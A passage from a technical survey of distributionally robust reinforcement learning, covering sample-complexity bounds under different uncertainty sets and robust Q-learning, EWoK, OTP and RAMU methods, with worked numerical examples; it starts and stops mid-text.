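| None (rho = 0) | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Total variation, rho = 0.2 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Chi-square, rho = 0.2 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| KL, rho = 0.2, p_min = 0.001 | 5 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹¹ |

The lower-bound theorems for KL and total variation cover only errors much smaller than 1, so the last column shows how the bounds compare but does not prove the minimum number of samples needed at ε = 1. The rows also describe protection against different changes, because a radius of 0.2 allows different kernels under each distance.

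Once rho reaches log(1/p_min), which is 6.9 for p_min = 0.001, the KL problem becomes easy. The adversary can then put all the probability on the worst next state that the nominal kernel allows, so the learner needs to know only which next states can occur, not how likely each one is. About SA/p_min samples, or 10⁷ in the example, are enough to see them all, regardless of ε.

Wang and colleagues leave a gap between the upper and lower bounds in some cases. They state in their introduction that the ratio between the two is at most the greater of 1/(1 − γ) and (1 − γ)/p_min, but their tables contain larger ratios. With p_min = 10⁻⁵ and a radius just under 0.01, the ratio should be at most 1,000 according to the introduction, but it is 10,000 in the tables.

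### Long-run average reward

Discounting suits tasks where early rewards matter more, but for a machine that runs indefinitely, the average reward per step is often a better criterion. The bounds then depend on the bias span instead of the factor 1/(1 − γ). A bias function gives the extra reward a run collects, compared with the long-run average, because of its starting state. Its span is the difference between its values at the best and worst starting states. H₀ is the span for the ordinary optimum and H_rho is the span for the robust one, each with a minimum of 1.

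Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, published matching upper and lower bounds for total variation in August. They show that some policy that is optimal for the nominal kernel loses at most rho × H₀ per step under the worst kernel. If ε is larger than this, up to constants, the learner can afford to ignore the uncertainty set, and the cost is SA min(H₀, H_rho)/ε². For a smaller ε, it is

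SA [min(H₀, H_rho) + rho H_rho²] / ε².

Their method samples every state-action pair N times as before and solves a discounted problem with γ close to 1. A second version doesn't require knowing the spans. It tries a range of discount factors, computes an ordinary and a robust policy for each, and keeps the policy with the highest guaranteed average.

According to this formula, robust learning can require more samples than ordinary learning, which seems to contradict the discounted result. With SA = 10⁴, ε = 0.01, rho = 0.2 and both spans equal to 50, the robust problem takes 5.5 × 10¹⁰ samples and the ordinary one 5 × 10⁹. The results differ because Yang and colleagues allow the uncertainty set's radius to be smaller than rho for some state-action pairs, while Shi and colleagues use the same radius for all. If every pair has radius rho, the adversary can always reach the worst state, and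 H_rho is at most 1/rho, here 5. The robust problem then takes 10⁹ samples, and a larger radius again reduces the number needed. An engineer who trusts parts of the simulator and gives them a smaller radius gets a less pessimistic policy but may need more samples to find it.

The result assumes that the problem is unichain, meaning that under every stationary policy and every kernel in the set, the process ends up in a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. A robot that could settle into either of two separate loops violates this assumption. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, September 2026) gives upper bounds that cover such cases for total variation, Wasserstein distances, KL and a family of divergences that includes chi-square up to a factor of 2. Under total variation or a Wasserstein distance, any positive radius is enough, because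 the adversary can give every next state some probability. Under KL, the nominal problem must be weakly communicating, meaning that apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good, some policy must lead from each state to each other one. The radius must also be below log(1/(1 − p_min)), where p_min is the probability of the rarest transition. This limit is the KL divergence produced by deleting that transition, so a smaller radius ensures that no kernel in the set removes a transition. With p_min = 0.001, the limit is about 0.001.

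The bound under these weaker assumptions is much weaker. Learning a policy takes on the order of SA H_rho²/(p_min² ε²) samples, so p_min = 0.001 alone contributes a factor of a million. Under KL, the span can grow exponentially with the number of states, as a family of examples in the paper shows. In experiments with 3 and 20 states, the error in the estimated average reward shrank roughly as 1/√N, as the theory predicts. The experiments did not measure how well the learned policies performed.

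### Large and continuous state spaces

All of these bounds grow at least in proportion to S, and the full kernel table grows as S². With a million states and ten actions, the table would have 10¹³ entries. If a state consists of positions and velocities, nobody can list the states. A learner must then generalise, using draws from some states to predict what happens in others.

In *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces*, Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues (2023) assume that the next state equals f(s, a) plus Gaussian noise, where f is an unknown smooth function. They model f with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty for every input. The learner repeatedly queries the state and action where the model's uncertainty is highest, updates the model, and finally plans with its predictions. The sample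 bounds depend on how much n observations can reveal about f, not on the number of states. For many common choices of smoothness, this quantity grows more slowly than n, so the prediction error goes to zero. Once the learner has the model, it can also train the robust policy on samples from the model, without querying the simulator again.

This recovers a guarantee for continuous states but requires strong assumptions about f. A smooth function with the same noise everywhere poorly describes the abrupt impact of a walking robot's foot on the ground. The KL bound still contains a factor that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). The method also needs a lot of computation. With a ten-dimensional state and 1,000 queries, the Gaussian process uses a matrix of 10⁸ entries, ten times as many as the kernel table for 1,000 discrete states. Finally, the analysis assumes that a planner can find the optimal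 robust policy for the learned model.

Gaussian noise gives every next state some probability density, so a KL ball can include states that a deterministic simulator could not reach. This protection is limited because shifting the mean by k standard deviations produces a KL divergence of k²/2, so a radius of 0.2 covers a shift of only 0.63 standard deviations. If the simulator's noise has a standard deviation of one millimetre, a steady one-millimetre error in the foot's position lies outside the ball.

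### When the sampled model is wrong

When samples come from a simulator, increasing the sample size N reduces the error in estimating the simulator's kernel (the nominal kernel), but not the difference between that kernel and the real one. The radius rho has to allow for that difference. If the real kernel lies in the ball of radius rho around the nominal kernel, the learned policy's robust value is a lower bound on its real return, and more samples only bring that value closer to the optimal robust value.

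Li and colleagues make the condition explicit by assuming that the deployment kernel belongs to a known set around the training kernel. They allow fairly general sets, as long as a small shift in the estimated centre does not change the set abruptly, and prove that on the order of S²AH⁴/ε² samples suffice for episodes of length H. Their method finds the equilibrium between the policy and the perturbation in the estimated problem using a solver that they assume is available. Finding this equilibrium can be NP-hard when the set is not rectangular, so a polynomial number of samples does not guarantee a practical method.

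Under total variation, the guarantee weakens gradually when the real kernel lies outside the ball. Suppose the real kernel is within κ > rho of the nominal kernel for every state and action. Some kernel in the ball is then within κ − rho of the real one. Since the robust values of different states differ by at most 1/(γ rho), the real return can fall below the robust value by at most (κ − rho)/(rho(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99 and rho = 0.2, this shortfall is at most 5 out of a possible 100 when κ = 0.21, and at most 25 when κ = 0.25.

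Such a calculation is impossible with KL or chi-square divergence if the real environment contains a transition that the simulator lacks, because the real kernel is then outside every ball of any finite radius around the simulator's kernel.

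## How many next-state samples a robust update needs

Planning with an estimated kernel took about 50,000 next-state draws per state-action pair in the running example, with a total variation radius of 0.2. Many reinforcement learning programs store no kernel at all. Q-learning keeps one value Q(s, a) for each pair and adjusts it after every transition:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ V(s′) ].

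Here s′ is the observed next state, V(s′) is the highest Q-value in that state, and α is a small step size. A target based on one next state is noisy, but it is right on average, so the noise cancels over many updates. In the earlier example, where the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, V(s′) averages 9, but the robust update at radius 0.2 needs an average of 7.

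### The bias of a single sample

The obvious approach, which treats the sampled next state as the whole kernel and lets the adversary act on it, converges to the wrong value. After a good draw, the adversary moves 0.2 of the probability to the bad state, which gives 8. After a bad draw, it can do no more harm, which gives 0. Updates converge to the average, 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so more of them do not remove the error.

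The cause is that the worst expectation is not linear in the nominal kernel. In the formula from the first section, it is the maximum over a number η of

η − E(η − V(s′))₊ − rho × (η − min V)₊.

Under the true kernel the best η is 10. With η fixed at 10, a good draw gives 8 and a bad draw gives 10 − 10 − 2 = −2, so the expected result is 7. The one-sample update instead uses the best η for each draw. For a bad draw that is η = 0, which raises the result from −2 to 0. Choosing η after the draw never lowers the result, so the bias is always optimistic. The robust updates for KL and chi-square are also maxima of this kind, so they have the same bias.

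For KL and chi-square it is much larger. One sampled next state gives a kernel with a single possible outcome, and a KL or chi-square adversary cannot add another. The one-sample robust update is therefore the same as the ordinary, non-robust update at any radius. The next table gives the average result when the learner applies the adversary to a batch of next states drawn from the same state and action, with rho = 0.2.

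| Next states in the batch | Total variation | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| True value | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.7 |

The total variation bias disappears quickly in this example, but not in every case. If the good state's nominal probability were exactly 0.2, the true worst-case expectation would be 0, but estimates from batches of 100 samples would still average 0.16. Small biases also accumulate. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.2 in every robust expectation makes the final values wrong by nearly 20.

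### Uncertainty sets that need only one sample

One way out is to change the uncertainty set so that the biased answer becomes the right one. The figure of 7.2 is the exact worst expectation for a set called R-contamination, which Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, used to build a robust form of Q-learning. It contains every distribution of the form

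(1 − rho) q + rho u,

where q is the nominal distribution over next states and u is any distribution at all. In other words, the environment behaves normally with probability 1 − rho, and otherwise the adversary chooses the next state. The worst choice of u puts everything on the lowest-valued state, so the worst expectation is (1 − rho) E V(s′) + rho min V. This is linear in the nominal kernel, and a single draw estimates it without bias. The learner only has to replace V(s′) in the Q-learning target with (1 − rho) V(s′) + rho min V.

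At the same radius, R-contamination is milder than total variation. With a radius of 0.2, an R-contamination adversary moves 20% of each next state's probability to the bad state. This includes 0.02 that was already there, so the good state's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.72. A total variation adversary takes the whole 0.2 from the good state, leaving it at 0.70. Wang and Zou prove that the contamination set lies inside the total variation ball, but then wrongly describe the total variation set as the less conservative of the two.

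Their algorithm follows one trajectory of a fixed exploratory policy and stores nothing beyond the Q-table. Roy and coauthors had proposed a sample-based robust method in 2017, but according to Wang and Zou it used a relaxed set that was no longer centred on the nominal kernel, and it converged only under a strict condition on the discount factor. The newer method needs no such condition. Up to constants and logarithms, it comes within ε of the optimal robust Q-values after

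1/(μ_min (1 − γ)⁵ ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min (1 − γ))

steps. In this bound μ_min is the share of time that the trajectory spends, in the long run, on its least frequent state-action pair, and t_mix is the mixing time, roughly how long the process takes to forget where it started.

The linear form that makes one sample enough also limits what the set can represent. The term γ × rho × min V is the same for every state and action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The rest is the ordinary update with discount factor γ(1 − rho), so the best policy under R-contamination is the best nominal policy for that smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and rho = 0.2, the new discount factor is 0.792, and a reward ten steps away has a weight of about 0.10 instead of 0.90. In 2021 Wang and Zou trained on a misspecified environment and found that robust Q-learning earned much more than ordinary Q-learning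 with the original discount factor. Ordinary Q-learning with the smaller discount factor should converge to the same policy as robust Q-learning, without needing min V.

Wang, Gadot and colleagues object that R-contamination is too conservative because it lets the adversary send the agent to any state. Total variation also allows this. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also by Wang and Zou, argues that the R-contamination set suits systems exposed to random disturbances, attacks and outliers. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses robust Q-learning with this set as its base method.

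A fixed penalty also gives a linear update. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) credits Kumar and coauthors (2023) with showing this for sets measured by a p-norm. For these sets, ordinary temporal-difference learning, a relative of Q-learning that evaluates a fixed policy, computes the robust value once a correction term is added. For total variation, the correction subtracts rho × (max V − min V) from the next state's value. In the example, a good draw then gives 8 and a bad draw gives −2, for an average of 7. This is the formula above with η fixed at the highest value of any state. It is exact as long as the best states have a total nominal probability of at least rho. If the good state had a nominal probability of only 0.1, the corrected average would be −1, although no state is worth less than 0.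 The fixed penalty therefore gives a lower bound on the total variation value, while R-contamination gives an upper bound.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, build the adversary's set from the sampled next states. Their method, for state spaces too large for a table, trains a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of its value (the critic). In the simplest version of their double-sampling set, the learner draws two next states, each with weight one half, and the adversary may shift weight between them. If it may shift 0.2, it can cut the good state's weight to 0.3 in a pair with one good and one bad state, which makes that pair worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. A pair of good states is worth 10 and a pair of bad states 0, so the average over pairs is 8.6. This is by definition the exact worst expectation for the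 set, so there is no bias to remove. However, the protection is modest, because even an adversary that could put all the weight on the worse draw would reach the bad state only 19% of the time. The method also requires two independent next states from the same point, which a single trajectory doesn't provide.

### Removing the bias with random batch sizes

If a designer keeps the KL set, larger batches reduce the bias but never eliminate it. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) removes it with multi-level Monte Carlo, which randomises the batch size.

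The KL column of the table shows the idea. The average result starts at 9.0 for one draw and falls by about half a point each time the batch doubles, on its way to 6.7. The true value is therefore 9.0 plus the sum of all the later changes. Nobody can compute infinitely many changes, but a learner can pick one of them at random and scale it up to stand for the rest. For each update it does the following:

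1. It picks n = 0, 1, 2, … with probability p_n = g(1 − g)ⁿ, where g is a constant.
2. It draws 2ⁿ⁺¹ next states from the same state and action.
3. It computes the worst expectation for the whole batch and subtracts the average of the worst expectations for the two halves.
4. It divides this difference by p_n and adds the value of the first next state drawn.

Suppose g = 5/8 and the learner picks n = 0, which has probability 0.625. It draws two next states, one good and one bad. The worst expectation for the pair is 1.95, while the two halves average 5. The difference of −3.05, divided by 0.625, is −4.9. The estimate is 5.1 if the good state came first and −4.9 if the bad one did. Neither is close to 6.7, and one is negative even though every value in the problem is at least 0. The expected value of the estimate, which is its average over many updates, is still exactly right.

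When g is above one half, an update takes 2g/(2g − 1) draws on average. For g = 5/8 the average is 5, but about one update in 135 takes 64 or more. When g is one half or less, the expected number is infinite. Liu and coauthors, who introduced this form of robust Q-learning in 2022, chose g in that range. Wang, Si and colleagues take g between 1/2 and 3/4. If g is too large, big batches become so rare, and their corrections so heavily weighted, that the variance can become infinite.

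They prove that on the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² p_min⁶ rho⁴)

draws suffice in expectation, where p_min is again the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. They call this the first such bound for a robust method that stores no kernel, although Wang and Zou had already proved one for R-contamination. The KL bound is enormous. Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the analysis applies only when rho is at most about p_min. With p_min = 0.001 and rho = 0.0005, the bound comes to about 10⁴⁵ draws in the running example. Their comparison lists a 2024 successor whose bound drops the dependence on rho and comes to 10²¹. Planning with a stored kernel would need about 5 × 10¹⁰ under the best current bound. Much of the difference probably comes from the proofs, but nobody has shown how much.

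In return, the algorithm saves memory, because the learner can discard each batch after use and store only the Q-table. It needs a generative model because it updates every state-action pair in each round.

### Drawing several next states and keeping one

EWoK, the method of Wang, Gadot and colleagues, leaves the update alone and changes the data instead. The worst kernel for KL is the nominal one with the low-valued next states made more likely, so the learner can imitate it by resampling. At each step EWoK draws N next states from the current state and action. It keeps one of them, with probability proportional to exp(−v(s′)/kappa), where v is the current value estimate and kappa is a temperature. The episode then continues from the state it kept, and any ordinary algorithm trains on the result. (The published formula first subtracts the batch's average value from v. That multiplies every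 weight by the same factor and makes no difference.)

With kappa = 5, the good state has weight exp(−2) = 0.135 and the bad state has weight 1. If N = 1, the adversary has only one sample to choose from, so the bad state keeps its nominal probability of 0.10. That probability rises to 0.17 for N = 2 and 0.35 for N = 10, and approaches 0.45 as N grows. A small batch weakens the adversary because the adversary can only choose a bad outcome that is already in the batch. With N draws, an outcome can become at most N times as likely as under the nominal kernel, so the training kernel stays within a KL divergence of log N from the nominal one. For N = 10 that limit is 2.3, however low kappa is.

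The radius that a fixed kappa gives depends on the values of the possible next states. With unlimited draws, kappa = 5 gives a KL radius of 0.41 in this example, but it would give only 0.002 if the two states were worth 10 and 9. The theory behind EWoK uses a separate kappa for each state and action, chosen to match rho. The practical program uses one kappa for all of them, so it protects most strongly where the possible next states differ most in value. Wang, Gadot and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed policy, repeatedly recomputing the exact worst kernel for the latest values shrinks the distance between those values and the robust ones by a factor of γ each time. Their proof doesn't cover finite batches or values from a neural network.

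Their experiments, in a paper last revised in February 2024, use both. One task was Cartpole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The simulator is deterministic, so they added random noise to the cart's position. They trained EWoK with N = 15 on top of two standard algorithms, Double DQN and PPO, then tested the policies with more noise or with a different gravity, cart mass, pole mass or pole length. As conditions moved away from those in training, EWoK scored better than the algorithms alone. It also beat agents trained on random values of the parameter being tested, even though each of those agents specialised in one parameter and EWoK trained only once.

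The harder tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that includes a two-legged walker. Each observation has 24 numbers and each action has 6. The researchers added noise to the actions because noise on the state could have produced physically impossible poses. They used N = 10. When they shifted the average of this noise in tests, EWoK's performance fell less than that of the underlying algorithms, SAC and TD3. EWoK also generally did better when they changed the joint damping or the length of the thigh or torso. On the running task, its reward was lower than the baseline's under nominal conditions and higher under the shifted ones.

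The theory does not fully explain these gains. On Cartpole, the testers raised the standard deviation of the noise to as much as ten times its training value, which is a KL divergence of about 47. With 15 draws, the training kernel's divergence cannot exceed 2.7. A change in gravity or pole length is not a KL perturbation in any useful sense, because it leads to states that the noise rarely or never produces. Training under unfavourable noise seems to have helped the policies handle other disturbances too, but that is an empirical finding about these tasks.

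Wang, Gadot and colleagues varied N and kappa on the walker tasks. Small batches improved little on the baseline, as the calculation above would suggest, but the improvement did not grow steadily with batch size. Lower values of kappa helped in the shifted environments. On the running task, a high kappa gave good scores under nominal conditions and much worse scores once conditions changed.

The extra draws added little training time in these simulators. A run of a million steps used ten million next states, but training took about six hours instead of five with SAC, and about seven instead of six with TD3. On Cartpole the difference was a minute or less. Physics engines like these take little time compared with training the neural networks. With a simulator that takes a tenth of a second per step, nine extra draws at each of a million steps would add more than ten days.

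The researchers say their method is limited because it must sample next states repeatedly from the same point. This is possible in a local simulator with reseeding, but not on a real robot. For such cases, they suggest drawing the next states from a learned model of the environment, which they leave to future work.

### Learning the threshold from earlier visits

A learner on a single trajectory gets only one next state per visit to a state-action pair, but it may return to that pair later and can use what it stored from earlier visits in place of a batch. In the calculation with η, a single draw gives an unbiased update once η is fixed at the right value. The learner therefore needs a good estimate of only one number per state-action pair, rather than of the whole kernel.

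Yang and coauthors used this idea in 2023, according to Jiao and Li. Their algorithm adjusts a number like η by small gradient steps while it adjusts the Q-values. The method works for many divergences, but the extra number has to settle faster than the Q-values, which slows the whole process. In the chi-square case, the error shrinks as t^(−1/3) after t steps, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary Q-learning.

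Jiao and Li avoid the slow adjustment under total variation. For that distance, the best η is the value that the next state reaches or exceeds with probability rho. The adversary takes probability from next states whose values are above this threshold and, if necessary, from some of those exactly at it. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, the learner does the same to its samples. It keeps a next state below the threshold and replaces one above it with the lowest-valued state in the table. If a next state is exactly at the threshold, the learner makes the same replacement with a probability that brings the total moved to rho.

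In the example the threshold is 10. No next state is worth more, so all of the 0.2 probability to be moved comes from the good state. That state has probability 0.9, so the learner redirects a good draw with probability 0.2/0.9 = 2/9. The good state's probability falls to 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7, and the average is 7. With three outcomes, worth 10, 8 and 0 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the threshold is 8. The learner redirects every draw worth 10 and redirects each draw worth 8 with probability 1/5. The redirection happens only in the update, so the environment continues from the state that actually occurred.

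To find the threshold for each state-action pair, the learner starts with an interval that must contain it, observes a fixed number of next states and checks what share of them is worth more than the interval's midpoint. The threshold lies in the upper half if this share is above rho and in the lower half if it is below. The learner keeps halving the interval until it is narrow, then computes the redirection probability from the shares above the interval's two ends. Small counting errors have a limited effect. If the learner counted 88 good next states out of 100 instead of 90, it would redirect 0.2/0.88 = 22.7% of good draws, and the average would be 6.95.

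The threshold depends on the values, which change during learning. Jiao and Li therefore divide the run into stages. During each stage, the Q-updates use the values from two stages earlier, for which the previous stage has already found thresholds. The learner also uses the same transitions to find thresholds for the values from one stage earlier. The values stay fixed while the learner finds their thresholds, and the learner never applies a threshold to a transition that helped set it.

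With probability close to 1, the result is within ε of the optimal robust Q-values after

1/(μ_min ε² (1 − γ)³ max(1 − γ, rho)) + t_mix/(μ_min (1 − γ))

steps, up to constants and logarithms. If the trajectory visits all 10⁴ pairs of the running example equally often and mixes within about a thousand steps, this is 5 × 10¹⁰ steps at rho = 0.2, or 14 hours at a million transitions per second. The corresponding bound for ordinary Q-learning is 10¹². As with planning under total variation, a larger radius makes the problem easier.

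Planning with a generative model needed 5 × 10⁸ samples, a hundred times fewer than the single-trajectory learner. The difference is a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Jiao and Li's version of the learner for a generative model has the same factor, so the single trajectory does not cause it. Plain Q-learning cannot avoid the factor even in the ordinary, non-robust problem. Variance reduction removes it there, but whether it would do so in the robust problem is an open question. The learner does use less memory, storing about a dozen numbers per state-action pair, or some 10⁵ in all, compared with 10⁷ for the kernel.

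The bound for the algorithm of Yang and coauthors is

(1/(1 − γ)⁶ + t_mix³) / (μ_min⁹ ε³ (1 − γ)⁹),

which is about 10⁶⁶ in the same example. The two figures do not measure the same task, since one is for chi-square and the other for total variation, and chi-square is harder even with a generative model. Jiao and Li chose it because it is the only case for which the earlier paper states an explicit rate. They also say that their own method relies on the structure of total variation and does not extend easily to other sets.

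Using Jiao and Li's algorithm would take some adaptation. The step sizes and the number of observations per halving depend on μ_min, which a learner normally does not know. The schedule also uses more than a third of the data in the first stage, when the values are still zero and the learner learns only the immediate rewards. Jiao and Li prove their bound but report no experiments.

### Deterministic dynamics, wrong values and missing actions

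All of these methods start from nominal next states, and a deterministic environment has only one for each state and action. The last column of the next table shows the effect on the earlier variant of the example, where the action always leads to the state worth 10 and the state worth 0 exists elsewhere. The radius is 0.2, except for EWoK, which uses kappa = 5.

| Method | Draws per update | Weakest access that suffices | Average, nominal 0.9 / 0.1 | Average, nominal 1 / 0 |
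|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with R-contamination | 1 | One trajectory | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Double sampling | 2 | Local simulator | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| Multi-level Monte Carlo with KL | 5 on average | Generative model | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| EWoK with N = 10 | 10 | Local simulator | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Threshold and redirection | 1 | One trajectory | 7.0 | 8.0 |

The three methods that draw several next states give 10 in the last column because their draws are all identical, so reweighting them changes nothing and the extra samples add no robustness. Wang, Gadot and colleagues had to add noise to both of their test environments for this reason. What the adversary can do then depends on the noise. If only the cart's position is noisy, the adversary can push the cart but cannot make the pole heavier. R-contamination and redirection still work without noise, because they can move probability to a state that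 the action never reaches.

For the same reason, R-contamination and redirection depend heavily on one entry of the value table. Every update uses the lowest value in the table, so an error in that entry affects all the others. Suppose the lowest true value is 50, but the trajectory never visits one of the states. Jiao and Li's algorithm starts all values at zero, so the unvisited state stays at zero. The learner treats it as the worst state and redirects a fifth of its samples there, which makes every robust expectation 10 too low. If the starting values were high, the learner would instead overlook a dangerous state it had never visited, and its robust expectations would be too high.

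Wrong value estimates can also make EWoK train the learner in an easier environment than the nominal one. If the network rates the bad state at 12 instead of 0, resampling with kappa = 5 favours the good state, and with many draws the bad state's probability drops from 0.10 to 0.07. This error tends to correct itself because the learner still reaches the bad state and learns its value. But an error about a state that nominal draws almost never produce may last for the whole run.

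The bounds for a single trajectory assume that the behaviour policy keeps returning to every state-action pair. If it visits the rarest pair once in a million steps, μ_min is 10⁻⁶, and the bound for redirection rises from 5 × 10¹⁰ steps to 5 × 10¹². If it never visits a pair, μ_min is zero and there is no guarantee. In Jiao and Li's algorithm, the Q-value of that pair stays at zero, so the final policy avoids the action whenever another has a higher Q-value, even if the untried action is the safest. More data from the same policy does not help, so the learner has to explore or start from a state and action it chooses.

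## Robustness from ordinary data by altering recorded transitions

Jiao and Li's learner replaces some recorded next states with the worst state in its value table. A program that controls a walking robot has no such table, but it can shift each recorded next state slightly in a harmful direction. The learner then updates on the resulting virtual transition, which never happens in the environment.

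Two methods do this with neural networks. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) introduced Optimal Transport Perturbations (OTP) in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, and Queeney and Benosman (2023) introduced risk-averse model uncertainty (RAMU) in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Both methods collect ordinary episodes from one training environment, with no adversary in the episodes and no changes to the simulator.

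In both papers, unsafe steps also incur a safety cost, and the policy must maximise its return while keeping its expected total safety cost within a budget. In OTP's robust version, the policy must stay within the budget under the kernel that is worst for safety and maximise its return under the kernel that is worst for return, which may be a different kernel.

### From a worst kernel to a shifted state

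OTP defines its uncertainty set by optimal transport. The user supplies a cost function d(x, y) for moving probability from next state x to next state y, which must be nonnegative and zero when x = y. A transport plan specifies how much probability to move from each x to each y, and the uncertainty set contains every distribution that can be obtained from the nominal one by a plan with an average cost of at most rho. If d is 1 whenever x and y differ, this set is the total variation ball.

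Finding the worst kernel seems to require a search over probability distributions on a continuous space. The main theorem of Queeney and colleagues replaces it with a search over functions g that shift each nominal next state x to a new state g(x):

worst expectation of V = min over g of E V(g(x)), subject to E d(x, g(x)) ≤ rho.

Both expectations are over next states drawn from the nominal kernel, and ordinary training data contain such states. The idea behind the theorem is that a transport plan specifies where the probability at each x moves, so choosing a kernel from the set amounts to choosing those destinations.

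With one dimension and a linear value function, we can solve this by hand. Let V(y) = 5y, d(x, y) = (x − y)² and rho = 0.04. The adversary lowers the expected next value most by making the average downward shift as large as possible. The average shift cannot exceed the square root of the average squared shift, which is at most √0.04 = 0.2, and it reaches that limit only if every next state shifts by the same amount. The worst choice is therefore g(x) = x − 0.2. If a robot moves from position 2 to position 3, the ordinary update uses a next value of 15 and the robust update uses 5 × 2.8 = 14. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the target falls from 14.5 to 13.6. For any linear value function with slope b, the expected next value falls by |b|√rho, even if the nominal kernel allows only one next state.

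The theorem is not quite correct as stated. A transport plan can split the probability at x between several destinations, but a function g has to send all of it to one. In the earlier example with nominal probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a transport cost of 1 and rho = 0.2, the worst expectation is 7, because the adversary moves part of the good state's probability to the bad state. Moving all of it would cost 0.9, which is over the limit, so g moves none and the formula gives 9. Queeney and colleagues assume that an optimal plan exists, as it does here, but their proof treats it as a function with one destination per state. The equation becomes correct if g may pick destinations at random. The linear example is unaffected, but with a deterministic g the formula can leave out a small probability of a large failure, such as a fall from a cliff slightly too far away for all the probability to be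 moved there within the limit.

### Training on virtual transitions

In practice, OTP computes the relative difference between the shifted change and the recorded change for each coordinate of the state, and d is the average of the squares of these differences. The experiments use rho = 0.0004, which makes the typical shift 2% of the recorded change, so a step from 2 to 3 becomes a step from 2 to 2.98.

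Training repeats the following steps:

1. The current policy acts in the nominal environment, and the program stores the transitions in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience.
2. The program draws a batch of 256 stored transitions.
3. Two small perturbation networks take each state, action and recorded next state, and output a percentage change for every coordinate. Gradient steps train one network to lower the estimated return from the shifted state and the other to raise the estimated safety cost. A penalty holds the average squared change near rho.
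4. The program computes r + γV(y) for the return, where y is the shifted next state, and the matching target for the safety cost. It adjusts its value networks towards these targets.
5. The policy improves against the new value estimates. It pursues return if the estimated safety cost is within the budget, and otherwise reduces the safety cost.

The limit on the shifts applies to the average over stored transitions, not to each state and action separately. Suppose the buffer holds two recorded moves, of 1 and 3 units, and the value function is linear. The most damaging choice shrinks the first by 0.9% and the second by 2.7%, which gives an average square of 0.0004. The user therefore sets only an average radius, and the perturbation network distributes the shifts across transitions, up to a cap of 4% per coordinate. The set of allowed shifts is not rectangular, so the theorem describes it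 only approximately.

### A distribution over kernels

OTP still trains an adversary, which acts only on stored data, but RAMU doesn't use one. Instead, the user specifies a probability distribution over kernels for each state and action, and a risk measure that determines how much weight the bad kernels get.

RAMU uses coherent distortion risk measures. A distortion risk measure ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and averages them with weights that depend only on rank. It is coherent if a worse outcome never gets less weight than a better one. The best-known example is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. The RAMU update with CVaR is

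Q(s, a) = r + γ × CVaR over kernels p of [ E V(s′) with s′ drawn from p ].

Inside the brackets is an ordinary expectation over the randomness of a single kernel. The pessimism concerns only which kernel is the right one.

Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to a distributionally robust problem, in which an adversary chooses the distribution over kernels. For CVaR, the adversary may multiply the probability of any kernel by at most 1/α. At α = 0.4, its best choice is to multiply the probabilities of the worst 40% of kernels by 2.5 and set the rest to zero. The expected value under this new distribution is the CVaR. Sorting the kernels by value therefore solves the adversary's problem, so the learner needs no min-max search.

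The equivalence is limited because the theorem's formula averages over kernels that stay fixed for a whole run, while the step-by-step update corresponds to drawing a new kernel at every step. The difference matters even with α = 1. Suppose a state has a safety cost of 1 per step and there are two equally likely kernels, one that keeps the process there forever and one that makes it leave after one step. With γ = 0.9, the expected total discounted cost is (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 if the kernel is fixed, but about 1.8 if it is redrawn at every step. A simulator's error in friction or body length usually stays fixed for a whole run.

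To imitate draws from the distribution, the program multiplies each coordinate's recorded change by 1 + x, where x is a random number between −20% and 20%. It does this five times for each recorded transition and sorts the resulting targets. Suppose the recorded step is from 2 to 3, V(y) = 5y, and the five values of x are −15%, −5%, 2%, 10% and 18%. The two lowest virtual next states are 2.85 and 2.95, with values 14.25 and 14.75. CVaR with α = 0.4 is their average, 14.5, compared with 15 for the recorded state.

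This estimate has two biases. With few draws, it is slightly optimistic. In the example, five draws give 14.5 on average, while the exact CVaR is 14.4. In a random environment, the estimate also has a pessimistic bias. Suppose the state is equally likely to move by +1 or −1. Scaling both moves by the same factor does not change the average position, so all the kernels have the same expected value and CVaR should subtract nothing. But the program sorts the five virtual states separately for each recorded outcome, so it favours small moves after a recorded +1 and large moves after a recorded −1, and subtracts 0.5 on average. The published tests used deterministic dynamics, which avoid the pessimistic bias.

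### Tests on changed bodies

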